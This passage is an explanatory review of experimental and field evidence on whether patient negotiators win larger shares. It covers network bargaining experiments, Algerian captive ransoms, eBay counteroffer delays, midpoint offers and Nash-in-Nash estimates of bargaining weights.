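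Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, separated fairness from a failure to reason ahead by having some subjects bargain with robots. Nobody needs to be fair to a robot, so if fairness were the whole explanation, offers to robots should have dropped to the equilibrium. They were only a little lower than offers to people. Records of which information the players looked at also showed that they did not work backwards from the last round. When the researchers taught some players to do this and matched them with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and the usual level. The trained players still had to deal with people who would refuse a low offer.

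People also underuse bargaining advantages other than patience. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let responders commit in advance to refusing low offers, which puts them in the same position as the proposer in an ultimatum game. Responders used this power, but less than the theory predicted and less aggressively than proposers use theirs.

Beliefs about what the other player will accept may explain why some experiments find an effect of patience and others don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, subjects with higher measured discount factors tended to demand more, but the link was weak. In the first five games, the only ones where it was significant, a discount factor higher by 0.1 went with a demand higher by about 0.7 per cent of the money. The payment schedules mattered more than this measured patience. Both players could see the schedules but not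 each other's discount factors, so the schedules were a proposer's best clue to what the other side would accept.

Manzini's proposers had a direct measure of their opponents' patience and ignored it. The results may differ because a payment schedule is easier to use than a measured discount factor. A proposer can respond to a payment schedule just by seeing that a month is longer than a week, but to respond to a discount factor he has to understand what the number means and believe that his opponent will act on it. Someone whose patience is hard to see may gain little from it unless he is willing to refuse offers, which risks losing the deal.

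## Did patient people earn more in the network experiment?

Each bargainer in the two-person experiments had only one possible partner, but most traders have several. Theorists who study bargaining on networks cite a laboratory experiment at the University of Pennsylvania as evidence that patient people earn more there too. Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010), in *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, found that people who took longer to close their deals got better terms.

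### One minute a game

Thirty-six people sat at computers, each at one position in a network. Any two linked people could share $2 if they agreed on a split. Each posted the percentage they wanted and could change it at any time. Once the two demands added up to exactly 100, one of the two people could press a button to close the deal. People could see their neighbours' demands, how many links and deals those neighbours could have, and the best offers their neighbours had from others. The game stopped after 60 seconds, and links without a deal paid nothing.

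Each position had a deal limit, which was often lower than its number of links. Chakraborty and colleagues designed 18 scenarios, each a network with a set of deal limits, and ran each three times. They randomly moved people to new positions before every game.

### What a good position was worth

People closed 1,271 deals in the 54 games and split 423 of them (33 per cent) equally. The average split was about 60 to 40. In an earlier session without deal limits, 82 per cent of deals were equal. Without limits, nobody can lose a partner to someone else, so people have little reason to accept less than half.

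People with more links tended to get a larger share of each deal. In the networks where some people had many links and others few, the correlation between a person's number of links and their share was 0.47. It was 0.59 when everyone could make only one deal. Having well-connected neighbours lowered a person's share, because those neighbours could deal with other people instead.

A higher deal limit also lowered a person's share. In one network everybody had four links, but half the people could make one deal and the other half three. When two people from different halves made a deal with each other, the one with the lower limit got 57 per cent on average. Someone who can make only one deal can take the best of four offers, while someone who wants three deals must also accept the third best. The person with the higher limit could still make more money, because three deals at 43 per cent bring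 in $2.58, while one at 57 per cent brings in $1.14.

Shares also depended on people further away in the network. One network contained six people who each had six links, all to neighbours with seven links, so their surroundings looked alike on the screen. The three whose neighbours could also deal with people who had no other partner got 35 per cent on average, while the other three got 57 per cent.

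These results broadly agree with network theory, but the splits were less unequal than balanced outcomes predict. In the games where everyone could make only one deal, someone with two neighbours who had no other links should have kept about 98 per cent. At least 30 deals should have been split this way, but only 10 gave anyone more than 90 per cent.

### Slow closers got better splits

Chakraborty and colleagues then averaged each person's results over all the games they had played. Across the 36 people, the correlation between the average time a person took to close a deal and their average share in closed deals was 0.67. Most people's average times were between about 10 and 30 seconds, and their average shares were only between about 45 and 55 per cent. With 36 people, a correlation this strong is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about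 0.4 to 0.8.

Two people who make a deal close it at the same moment, and their shares add up to 100 per cent, so the average share is 50 per cent however long the deal takes. The correlation means that when a habitually slow closer dealt with a habitually quick one, the slow one tended to get more.

One would expect patient people to earn more if patience were a source of bargaining power, but the network experiment did not measure patience in the sense the theory uses. The money on a link stayed at $2 throughout the game. Even someone who discounts the future at 50 per cent a year would lose only about two ten-thousandths of a cent by waiting a minute for $2. Discounting within a game was therefore negligible for everyone, so differences in it can't explain why some people waited longer.

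### What else could produce the correlation

Toughness could produce the same pattern. Suppose one person asks for 60 per cent on every link and never accepts less, while everyone else asks for half and gives in after a while. The high demands make the stubborn person's deals close late and on good terms, even if that person hates waiting. A patient person who asked for half would close quickly and get half.

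Attitudes to risk are another possible explanation. Waiting did not directly reduce earnings, but a neighbour could close a deal with someone else in the meantime, or the minute could run out. A person who worried less about these risks could hold out longer. This matches the version of the alternating-offers game in which people settle because the talks might collapse. In that version, the party less averse to risk gets more, even without being more patient.

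The way people closed deals may also have mattered. One person posted a demand, the other matched it, and the first then pressed a button to close the deal. The first person got 53.6 per cent on average and the second got 46.4, a gap that covers most of the range of average shares across the 36 people. Somebody who posts a demand and waits for others to match it will often be on the better side of this gap and will often close late. Chakraborty and colleagues had not designed the procedure to favour either side, and they attributed the gap to some psychological effect.

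Because people were randomly reassigned to positions, most of the luck of getting a good position evened out over 54 games, though not all of it. People closed about 71 deals each, and in a typical deal one side got 10 points more than half and the other 10 points less. Even if everyone bargained equally well, chance would leave the highest and lowest averages among the 36 people about five points apart. The observed gap was about ten, so some of the difference between people looks personal. Random reassignment can't show which personal trait was responsible, because people keep all their traits when they change positions.

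The correlation also leaves out the deals that people failed to make. About 7.9 per cent of the money went unclaimed, and 4.5 percentage points of that came from linked pairs who could still have made a deal with each other. Chakraborty and colleagues call this loss the price of obstinacy. At least one such pair was left at the end of 36 of the 54 games. A simple computer procedure that closed available deals at random claimed almost exactly as much of the money as people did. People found better combinations of partners, but lost the gain by failing to agree.

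The study's introduction says that patient people "tend to make more money", but the correlation is with their share of closed deals, not with total earnings. If slow closers also more often ended up with nothing, their average share would overstate what they earned. By a rough calculation, a slow closer who averaged 55 per cent would earn about $78 from 71 deals, and a quicker one who averaged 45 per cent would earn about $64. The slower person would have to miss 13 more deals than the quicker one to lose that advantage. People missed about six deals each on average, so the best bargainers probably came out ahead. But for someone at 52 per cent compared with someone at 48, six extra missed deals would cancel the gain.

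The existing data could settle some of this. One could compare each person's total earnings with their average closing time, counting missed deals as zero, and check whether slow closers opened with higher demands. If closing time and earnings were no longer correlated among people who opened with similar demands, toughness would be a better explanation than patience.

### How theorists have used the finding

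Kanoria writes that a more patient player has more bargaining power, all else being equal, as in Rubinstein's game, and cites the Pennsylvania study as evidence that "empirical findings confirm this". Bayati and colleagues say more cautiously that patience correlated positively with earnings, but they also mention this alongside Rubinstein's result. Chakraborty and colleagues, who ran the study, list both this finding and the advantage of the person whose demand the other had matched as curiosities that seem "more about psychological dynamics than economics".

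The researchers' own description fits their design better. Refusing an offer cost everyone the same in the Pennsylvania games, so nobody had the advantage that patience gives in Rubinstein's game. This removes one reason for thinking that the fractions in unequal-division solutions come from patience, but the theory still holds because it allows any fractions, whatever their cause.

Kanoria also mentions an older study in which the sociologists Skvoretz and Willer estimated the effects of particular pairs of people and corrected for them to see the effects of network structure more clearly. The study supports the idea that personal differences exist, but it provides no evidence on whether patience is one of them.

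### Sources of unequal shares in other networks

Other experiments have found several reasons for unequal shares on networks. In *Bargaining and Network Structure*, Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005) split groups of seven in Barcelona into two small markets, one with two sellers and one buyer and the other with two sellers and two buyers. Each pair could divide 2,500 in the first round, 2,400 in the second and so on. After four games, the researchers added one link between the two markets.

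In theory, the effect of a new link depends entirely on where it goes. A link between the lone buyer and a seller in the other market should not change prices. A link between one of the two competing sellers and a buyer in the other market should spread competition, leaving every seller with just 200, the payoff for making no deal. Sellers did earn less after the second kind of link, as predicted. When both buyers and both sellers in the larger market could trade with each other, its sellers averaged about 1,280 after the first kind of link and about 850 after the second. That is a drop of about a third for sellers who were not part of the new link, but it is much smaller than the theory predicted.

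Charness and colleagues also found that people with only one link did worse, even where a second link should make no difference. They suggest that having a single partner makes people nervous. People were also less willing to accept a given offer when others had received more in the same position in earlier games. Neither effect has to do with patience. Delay also reduced the amount to divide by the same 100 per round, whoever was bargaining.

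In the four-person line described earlier, the link between time and shares depended on a player's position. Agranov and Elliott, in *Commitment and (In)Efficiency*, found that being in the second pair to agree hurt the strong players in the middle, who had lost their alternative partner by then, but helped the weak players at the ends. When the middle link was worth 25 and the pairs formed efficiently, weak players earned 7.7 if their pair agreed first and 9.9 if it agreed second.

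Better bargainers might also close deals faster, so Agranov and Elliott compared the same people when they closed first and when they closed second. Strong players still earned more when they closed first, 12.0 against 10.1, so here the timing mattered and not just the person. A similar comparison would have strengthened the Pennsylvania result, which averages each person over every position they held. In Agranov and Elliott's experiment, everyone faced the same 1 per cent chance that each round would be the last, so this study did not vary the cost of delay between people either.

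In other experiments, the deals depended on information. Gallo (2020), in *Communication Networks in Markets*, studied buyers and sellers who learn about past deals through their contacts. In his model, everyone in a group gets the same outcome, which depends on the group's least connected members. Groups with many evenly spread links should therefore get better deals. Gallo assigned groups of six to four different networks and reports that the results supported these predictions.

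In *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl (2025) mapped who traded with whom in 24 Ugandan villages, had villagers bargain in pairs, and varied whether people learned who they were bargaining with. The number of trading links a person had affected demands in the predicted direction when one of the two knew the network positions, but not when both did. It affected earnings and the chance of agreement in either case. An advantage from outside the laboratory can therefore affect bargaining inside it, though its effect on demands depends on who knows about it. However, the experiment varied only what people knew about each other, not their links, and people with many links may also differ in wealth or confidence.

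### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would randomly assign different costs of delay to people on a network, much as the two-person experiments did with weekly and monthly payments. For example, earnings from a deal could lose 1 per cent of their value for each second of bargaining for some people and half a per cent for others. The game would need no deadline, since everyone would have a reason to settle. In an isolated pair, the alternating-offers game with rapid offers gives two thirds of the money to the person whose earnings lose value half as fast.

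The same people would also play on a line of four like the one in Agranov and Elliott's experiment, with 20 on each end link and 15 on the middle link. The table gives a middle person's predicted payoff from a deal with an end person. The unequal-division solution in the last column uses the same fractions as for the isolated pair.

| Who loses value more slowly | Isolated pair | Line of four |
|---|---|---|
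| Neither | 10 | 11.7 |
| The middle people | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| The end people | 6.7 | 10 |

Moving the patience advantage from the end people to the middle people should raise a middle person's payoff by 6.7 in an isolated pair but only by about 3.8 on the line. The effect is smaller on the line because an impatient middle person can limit the loss by threatening to deal with the other middle person. Competition can even remove the reward for patience. In Li's market, for example, patient and impatient sellers get the same price. Without the isolated pairs for comparison, a small effect on the line could mean either that people ignore delay costs or that competition hides the effect of those costs.

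Everybody would play with both costs of delay and in both positions. Comparing each person's results across these conditions would then avoid mistaking toughness or boldness for patience. Games that ended without a deal would count as zero.

The researchers would also have to decide whether people see each other's costs of delay. The theory assumes they do, and the Ugandan results suggest this can change what people ask for. In some games in the earlier Pennsylvania session, people had a private fee for each deal. When the fee was secretly zero for everyone, people closed 93 to 97 per cent of the possible deals, compared with 72 to 85 per cent when everyone knew there were no fees. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that people are more obstinate when they are sure their partner has no costs. But the games with fees came later in the session, so practice may explain part of the difference.

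All of this would test whether a lower cost of delay earns a larger share, but not whether people who are patient by temperament earn more. To find that out, the researchers would have to measure, before the bargaining starts, how each person values delayed money, and compare this with total earnings. The link may well be weak, as it was in the two-person experiments, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 reliably takes about 85 people, more than twice as many as took part in Pennsylvania. If neither temperament nor randomly assigned costs predicted earnings, but slow closers still got better splits, the most likely explanation would be that they asked for more.

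## What do real negotiations show about patience and power?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely assign bargainers their costs of delay, so they rely on records of offers, prices and dates from real negotiations. None of the main field studies measures how patient either side was. Some have data on delays, which may signal patience, and others have only offers or prices. Kim and colleagues, whose experiment assigned delays at random, describe the field evidence as indirect and "at best only weakly favorable" to the claim that patient bargainers get a larger share.

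### Ransoms in Algiers

Between 1575 and 1692, Spanish missions sailed to Algiers to buy back people whom Barbary pirates had captured and sold as slaves. Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018), in *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, collected the notaries' records of 22 missions, which cover 4,680 captives. One entry describes a 41-year-old man from Valladolid who had spent 15 months in captivity. His ransom was 160 pesos, of which his family or friends had sent 50.

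The slave owners didn't know how much money had arrived for a particular captive. The missions had instructions to delay and to "pretend to not be interested" in the captives they most wanted. In theory, this should lower the price. Rescuers who value a captive highly lose more by leaving him behind, so a long delay suggests that they value him less.

In a simple comparison, each extra year in captivity went with a ransom about 1 per cent lower. This probably understates the effect, because owners who overestimated a captive's value asked too much, so he was held longer and still cost more. To correct for this, Ambrus and colleagues used the distance from each captive's home to the nearest of the five Spanish cities from which the missions worked. News and money travelled slowly, so captives from remote towns waited longer for reasons unrelated to their value. By this method, a year's delay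 cut the ransom by 6 to 8 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and for captives whose families are known to have sent money the plausible range is 3 to 14 per cent. Being a year older at capture lowered the ransom by only about 1 per cent, so ageing explains little of the fall.

The study measures delay rather than patience. Families in remote towns were no more willing to wait than others, but their letters took longer, and the owners seem to have mistaken this for a lack of interest. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that a buyer who seems able to do without a deal pays less.

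A lower ransom also doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain for the rescuers. Ambrus and colleagues estimate that the owners' first price was about 65 per cent of what a typical captive was worth to the rescuers. If he was worth 100, paying that price at once left a gain of 35. A year later the ransom would be about 60 and his value about 97, since they estimate that captivity reduced it by nearly 3 per cent a year. The gain would then be about 37, which was worth about 35 at the start at their estimated interest rate of 6.6 per cent. By this rough calculation, waiting a year left the rescuers about as well off as paying at once.

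Earlier work on wage negotiations found weaker links between delay and price. As Ambrus and colleagues recount, Card found almost no relationship between wages and the length of negotiations in Canadian contracts from 1964 to 1985. McConnell found that longer strikes went with lower wages in American contracts, but the result depended on the statistical model.

### Slow replies on eBay

On eBay, a buyer can offer less than the listed price, and the two sides can then exchange offers. In the period these studies cover, each side could make up to three offers, and each offer lasted 48 hours. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied negotiations over more than 25 million listings. One third ended in immediate agreement, as the alternating-offers game predicts when both sides have complete information. Most of the others failed or ended in a later agreement.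 The study found that bargainers with more power and better outside options got better outcomes. But eBay's records contain offers, times and trading histories, not discount rates, so this finding doesn't show that patience earns a larger share.

Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used the same records to ask what happens when one side takes longer to make a counteroffer. They had about 7.5 million counteroffers from sellers and 1.9 million from buyers. Slow repliers may be selling different things from quick ones, so Fong and Waisman predicted each delay from how long the same person had taken in their previous negotiation, with a different partner and over a different item. Somebody who is rarely online this week replies slowly to everyone. The table shows the estimated effects of doubling the average delay, which was about 5.4 hours for sellers and 6.1 for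 buyers:

| Outcome | Seller takes twice as long | Buyer takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Other side makes a counteroffer | 6% less often | 4% less often |
| Other side accepts | 2% less often | 5% more often |
| Other side declines | 3% more often | 3% more often |
| Item sells to this buyer | 4% less often | no clear effect |
| Price if it sells | about $0.74 higher | no clear effect |

Slow sellers got slightly better prices but lost some sales. The chance of a sale was about 30 per cent, and doubling the delay lowered it by 1.3 percentage points. On these figures, waiting was profitable only if the seller stood to gain less than about $16 from the sale. The estimated price gain of $0.74 may be too high, because it comes only from completed sales, and buyers who stayed after a long wait may have been more eager to buy than those who left.

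Ordinary discounting can't explain these effects. Someone who discounted the future at 50 per cent a year would lose about 4 cents by waiting 5.4 hours for $120. Fong and Waisman suggest instead that people treat a slow reply as a sign that the other side has little to gain from the deal. Consistent with this, sellers who had listed an item above the price of similar goods took longer to reply, as did buyers who had opened with low offers. Long delays also had less effect when the original offer had arrived between midnight and 5 a.m., when the other person was probably asleep.

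Buyers tended to give up when sellers were slow, while sellers tended to accept when buyers were slow. Fong and Waisman suggest that buyers may be more patient, may value the items less, or may find another seller more easily than a seller finds another buyer. The records can't separate these explanations, so a delay isn't clear evidence of patience.

### Meeting halfway

Many negotiators split the difference between the last two offers, a rule that requires no information about patience. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021), Keniston, Larsen and colleagues collected full sequences of offers from seven settings: used cars, insurance claims, a Spanish television game show, rickshaw rides in Jaipur, houses in Colorado, international tariffs and eBay. In all seven, offers clustered at the midpoint between the previous two. If a seller asks for $200 and the buyer offers $160,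 the seller's next offer is unusually likely to be $180.

People were also more likely to accept a midpoint offer than one slightly better for them. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), adds that midpoint offers are less likely to make the other side walk away.

The midpoint between two offers need not split the surplus equally. Suppose a seller values a good at 40 and a buyer values it at 100. If she asks for 95 and he offers 55, the midpoint is 75, which gives her 35 and him 25. If she had asked for 85, the midpoint would have been 70 and they would have gained equally. So even if everyone met halfway, patience could still matter by affecting how boldly people open. But sellers were less likely to propose the midpoint after an extremely low offer, which limits this effect.

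The settings differ greatly in how much a party loses by refusing an offer. A rickshaw negotiation took 55 seconds on average, while an insurance claim could take many months. The cluster appeared in both, so the custom doesn't depend on how much the parties lose by waiting.

Keniston and colleagues observe the parties' offers and whether they agree, but not how patient they are. In the used-car market, buyers making their first counteroffer moved 39 per cent of the way towards the seller's price on average, and sellers then moved only 18 per cent of the way towards the buyer's. The sellers include banks and car-rental companies, which may well be patient, but they can also put the car up for sale again and may know more about it than the buyer does.

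### Estimating weights from prices

Economists who study hospitals, insurers and medical devices often see only the negotiated prices. To estimate bargaining power, they assume each buyer and seller agree on the generalised Nash solution while taking every other pair's deal as given. They call this approach "Nash-in-Nash", because the pairs' Nash solutions together form a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose an insurer has contracts with two similar hospitals, A and B. Each hospital spends 600 to treat a patient and receives 900 from the insurer. If the insurer lost A, A's patients would go to B at 900 each, and the insurer would lose 300 per patient in premiums because its customers want a choice of hospitals. The contract with A is worth 900 + 300 = 1,200 per patient to the insurer before it pays A. The surplus is 1,200 − 600 = 600, and A gains 900 − 600 = 300, so A's bargaining weight is 300/600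 = 0.5. Each hospital's price affects the surplus from the other's contract, so an economist has to solve for both insurer-hospital pairs together.

The price of 900 is the only number in this calculation that comes directly from the contracts. The economist has to estimate the hospitals' costs and the lost premiums, and any error goes into the weight:

| Estimated cost per patient | Estimated lost premiums | Hospital's weight |
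|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 150 | 0.67 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.40 |

If the weight measured patience, the second row would mean that the insurer's discount rate was twice the hospital's, even though the two sides and their contract are the same in every row. Information, skill and an unrecorded rival offer can distort the weight in the same way. It is also hard to tell whether a larger share comes from a greater weight or a better fallback.

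In *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016) estimated a model of negotiations between American television channels and the companies that distribute them. They found that large distributors such as Comcast negotiated fees about 25 per cent lower than smaller ones. Suppose a channel is worth 8 per subscriber to any distributor and costs nothing to supply to an additional subscriber. If a small distributor pays 4 and a large one pays 3, the small distributor's bargaining weight is 0.5 and the large one's is 0.625.

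Patience alone would explain this difference in bargaining power only if the large distributor's discount rate were 40 per cent lower than the small one's, for instance 6 per cent a year instead of 10. That is possible, since large companies can often borrow at lower interest rates. But a channel also loses far more viewers if its talks with a large distributor fail, and a large distributor may have better negotiators, so the estimate links bargaining power to size without identifying the cause.

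The ransom study gives a clearer example, because its model assumes that both sides discount at the same rate. Ambrus and colleagues used the estimated model to calculate how the surplus would have been divided if the owners had sold captives in other ways. The last two columns, which are not in their study, show what an economist would conclude by reading the owners' share of the remaining surplus as a Nash weight and the weight as patience:

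| How the owners sell | Owners | Spaniards | Lost | Owners' apparent weight | Apparent ratio of owners' discount rate to Spaniards' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One captive at a time, with a new price at each mission | 31.5% | 54.3% | 14.2% | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| Ten captives at a time | 43.4% | 47.0% | 9.6% | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| One captive at a time, with a single final offer | 45.1% | 36.3% | 18.6% | 0.55 | 0.8 |

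The true ratio in the model is 1 in every row. The Spaniards have an advantage in the first row because the owners don't know what each captive is worth to his rescuers. If the owners knew, they would take the whole surplus, since only they make offers in this model. Selling ten captives together helps the owners because the high and low values partly cancel out, which makes the value of the group easier to guess.

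Economists sometimes know how long a negotiation took but not the price agreed. Goetz, in *Broadband Mergers and Dynamic Bargaining*, had no data on the fees that American internet providers negotiated with Netflix, so the estimates rely partly on how long the companies took to agree. Since those delays are already used in the estimates, they can't also serve as an independent measure of either side's patience.

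### Data that could isolate patience

A researcher would need to observe something that makes waiting worse for one side and changes nothing else about the deal. Fong and Waisman suggest looking at products with deadlines, such as tickets to a sporting event, and measuring outside options by counting the substitutes on sale at the time. Counting substitutes is simpler to apply than using deadlines, because a ticket becomes worthless to both sides after the event, so its deadline makes waiting worse for the buyer as well as the seller.

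An online marketplace could run a better test by charging randomly chosen sellers a small fee for each day an item stays unsold. Sellers could withdraw the item at any time without paying more, so their fallback would stay almost the same. Random selection would make the charged and uncharged sellers similar in skill, information and the goods they sell. If the site showed the fee to only half of the buyers, researchers could also separate the effect of being impatient from the effect of looking impatient. They would have to count unsold items too, because sellers can get higher prices on completed sales and still lose overall, as eBay's slow sellers may.

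Without an experiment, researchers would need to follow the same negotiators over many deals while their borrowing costs changed. Each negotiator's skill would stay roughly constant, so a change in their share after borrowing costs rose would be better evidence about patience than a comparison between people. Records of what only one side knew would also help. Ambrus and colleagues had such records for 908 captives, showing how much money had come from home.

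Long negotiations would best test whether patience earns a larger share, because discount rates hardly affect the price when talks are likely to break down soon. Insurance claims last long enough for interest rates to matter, and claimants probably differ a good deal in how urgently they need the money. Keniston and colleagues studied more than 74,000 claims, with data on every offer and the final settlement. A researcher would still need to know what each claimant paid to borrow while the claim was open.
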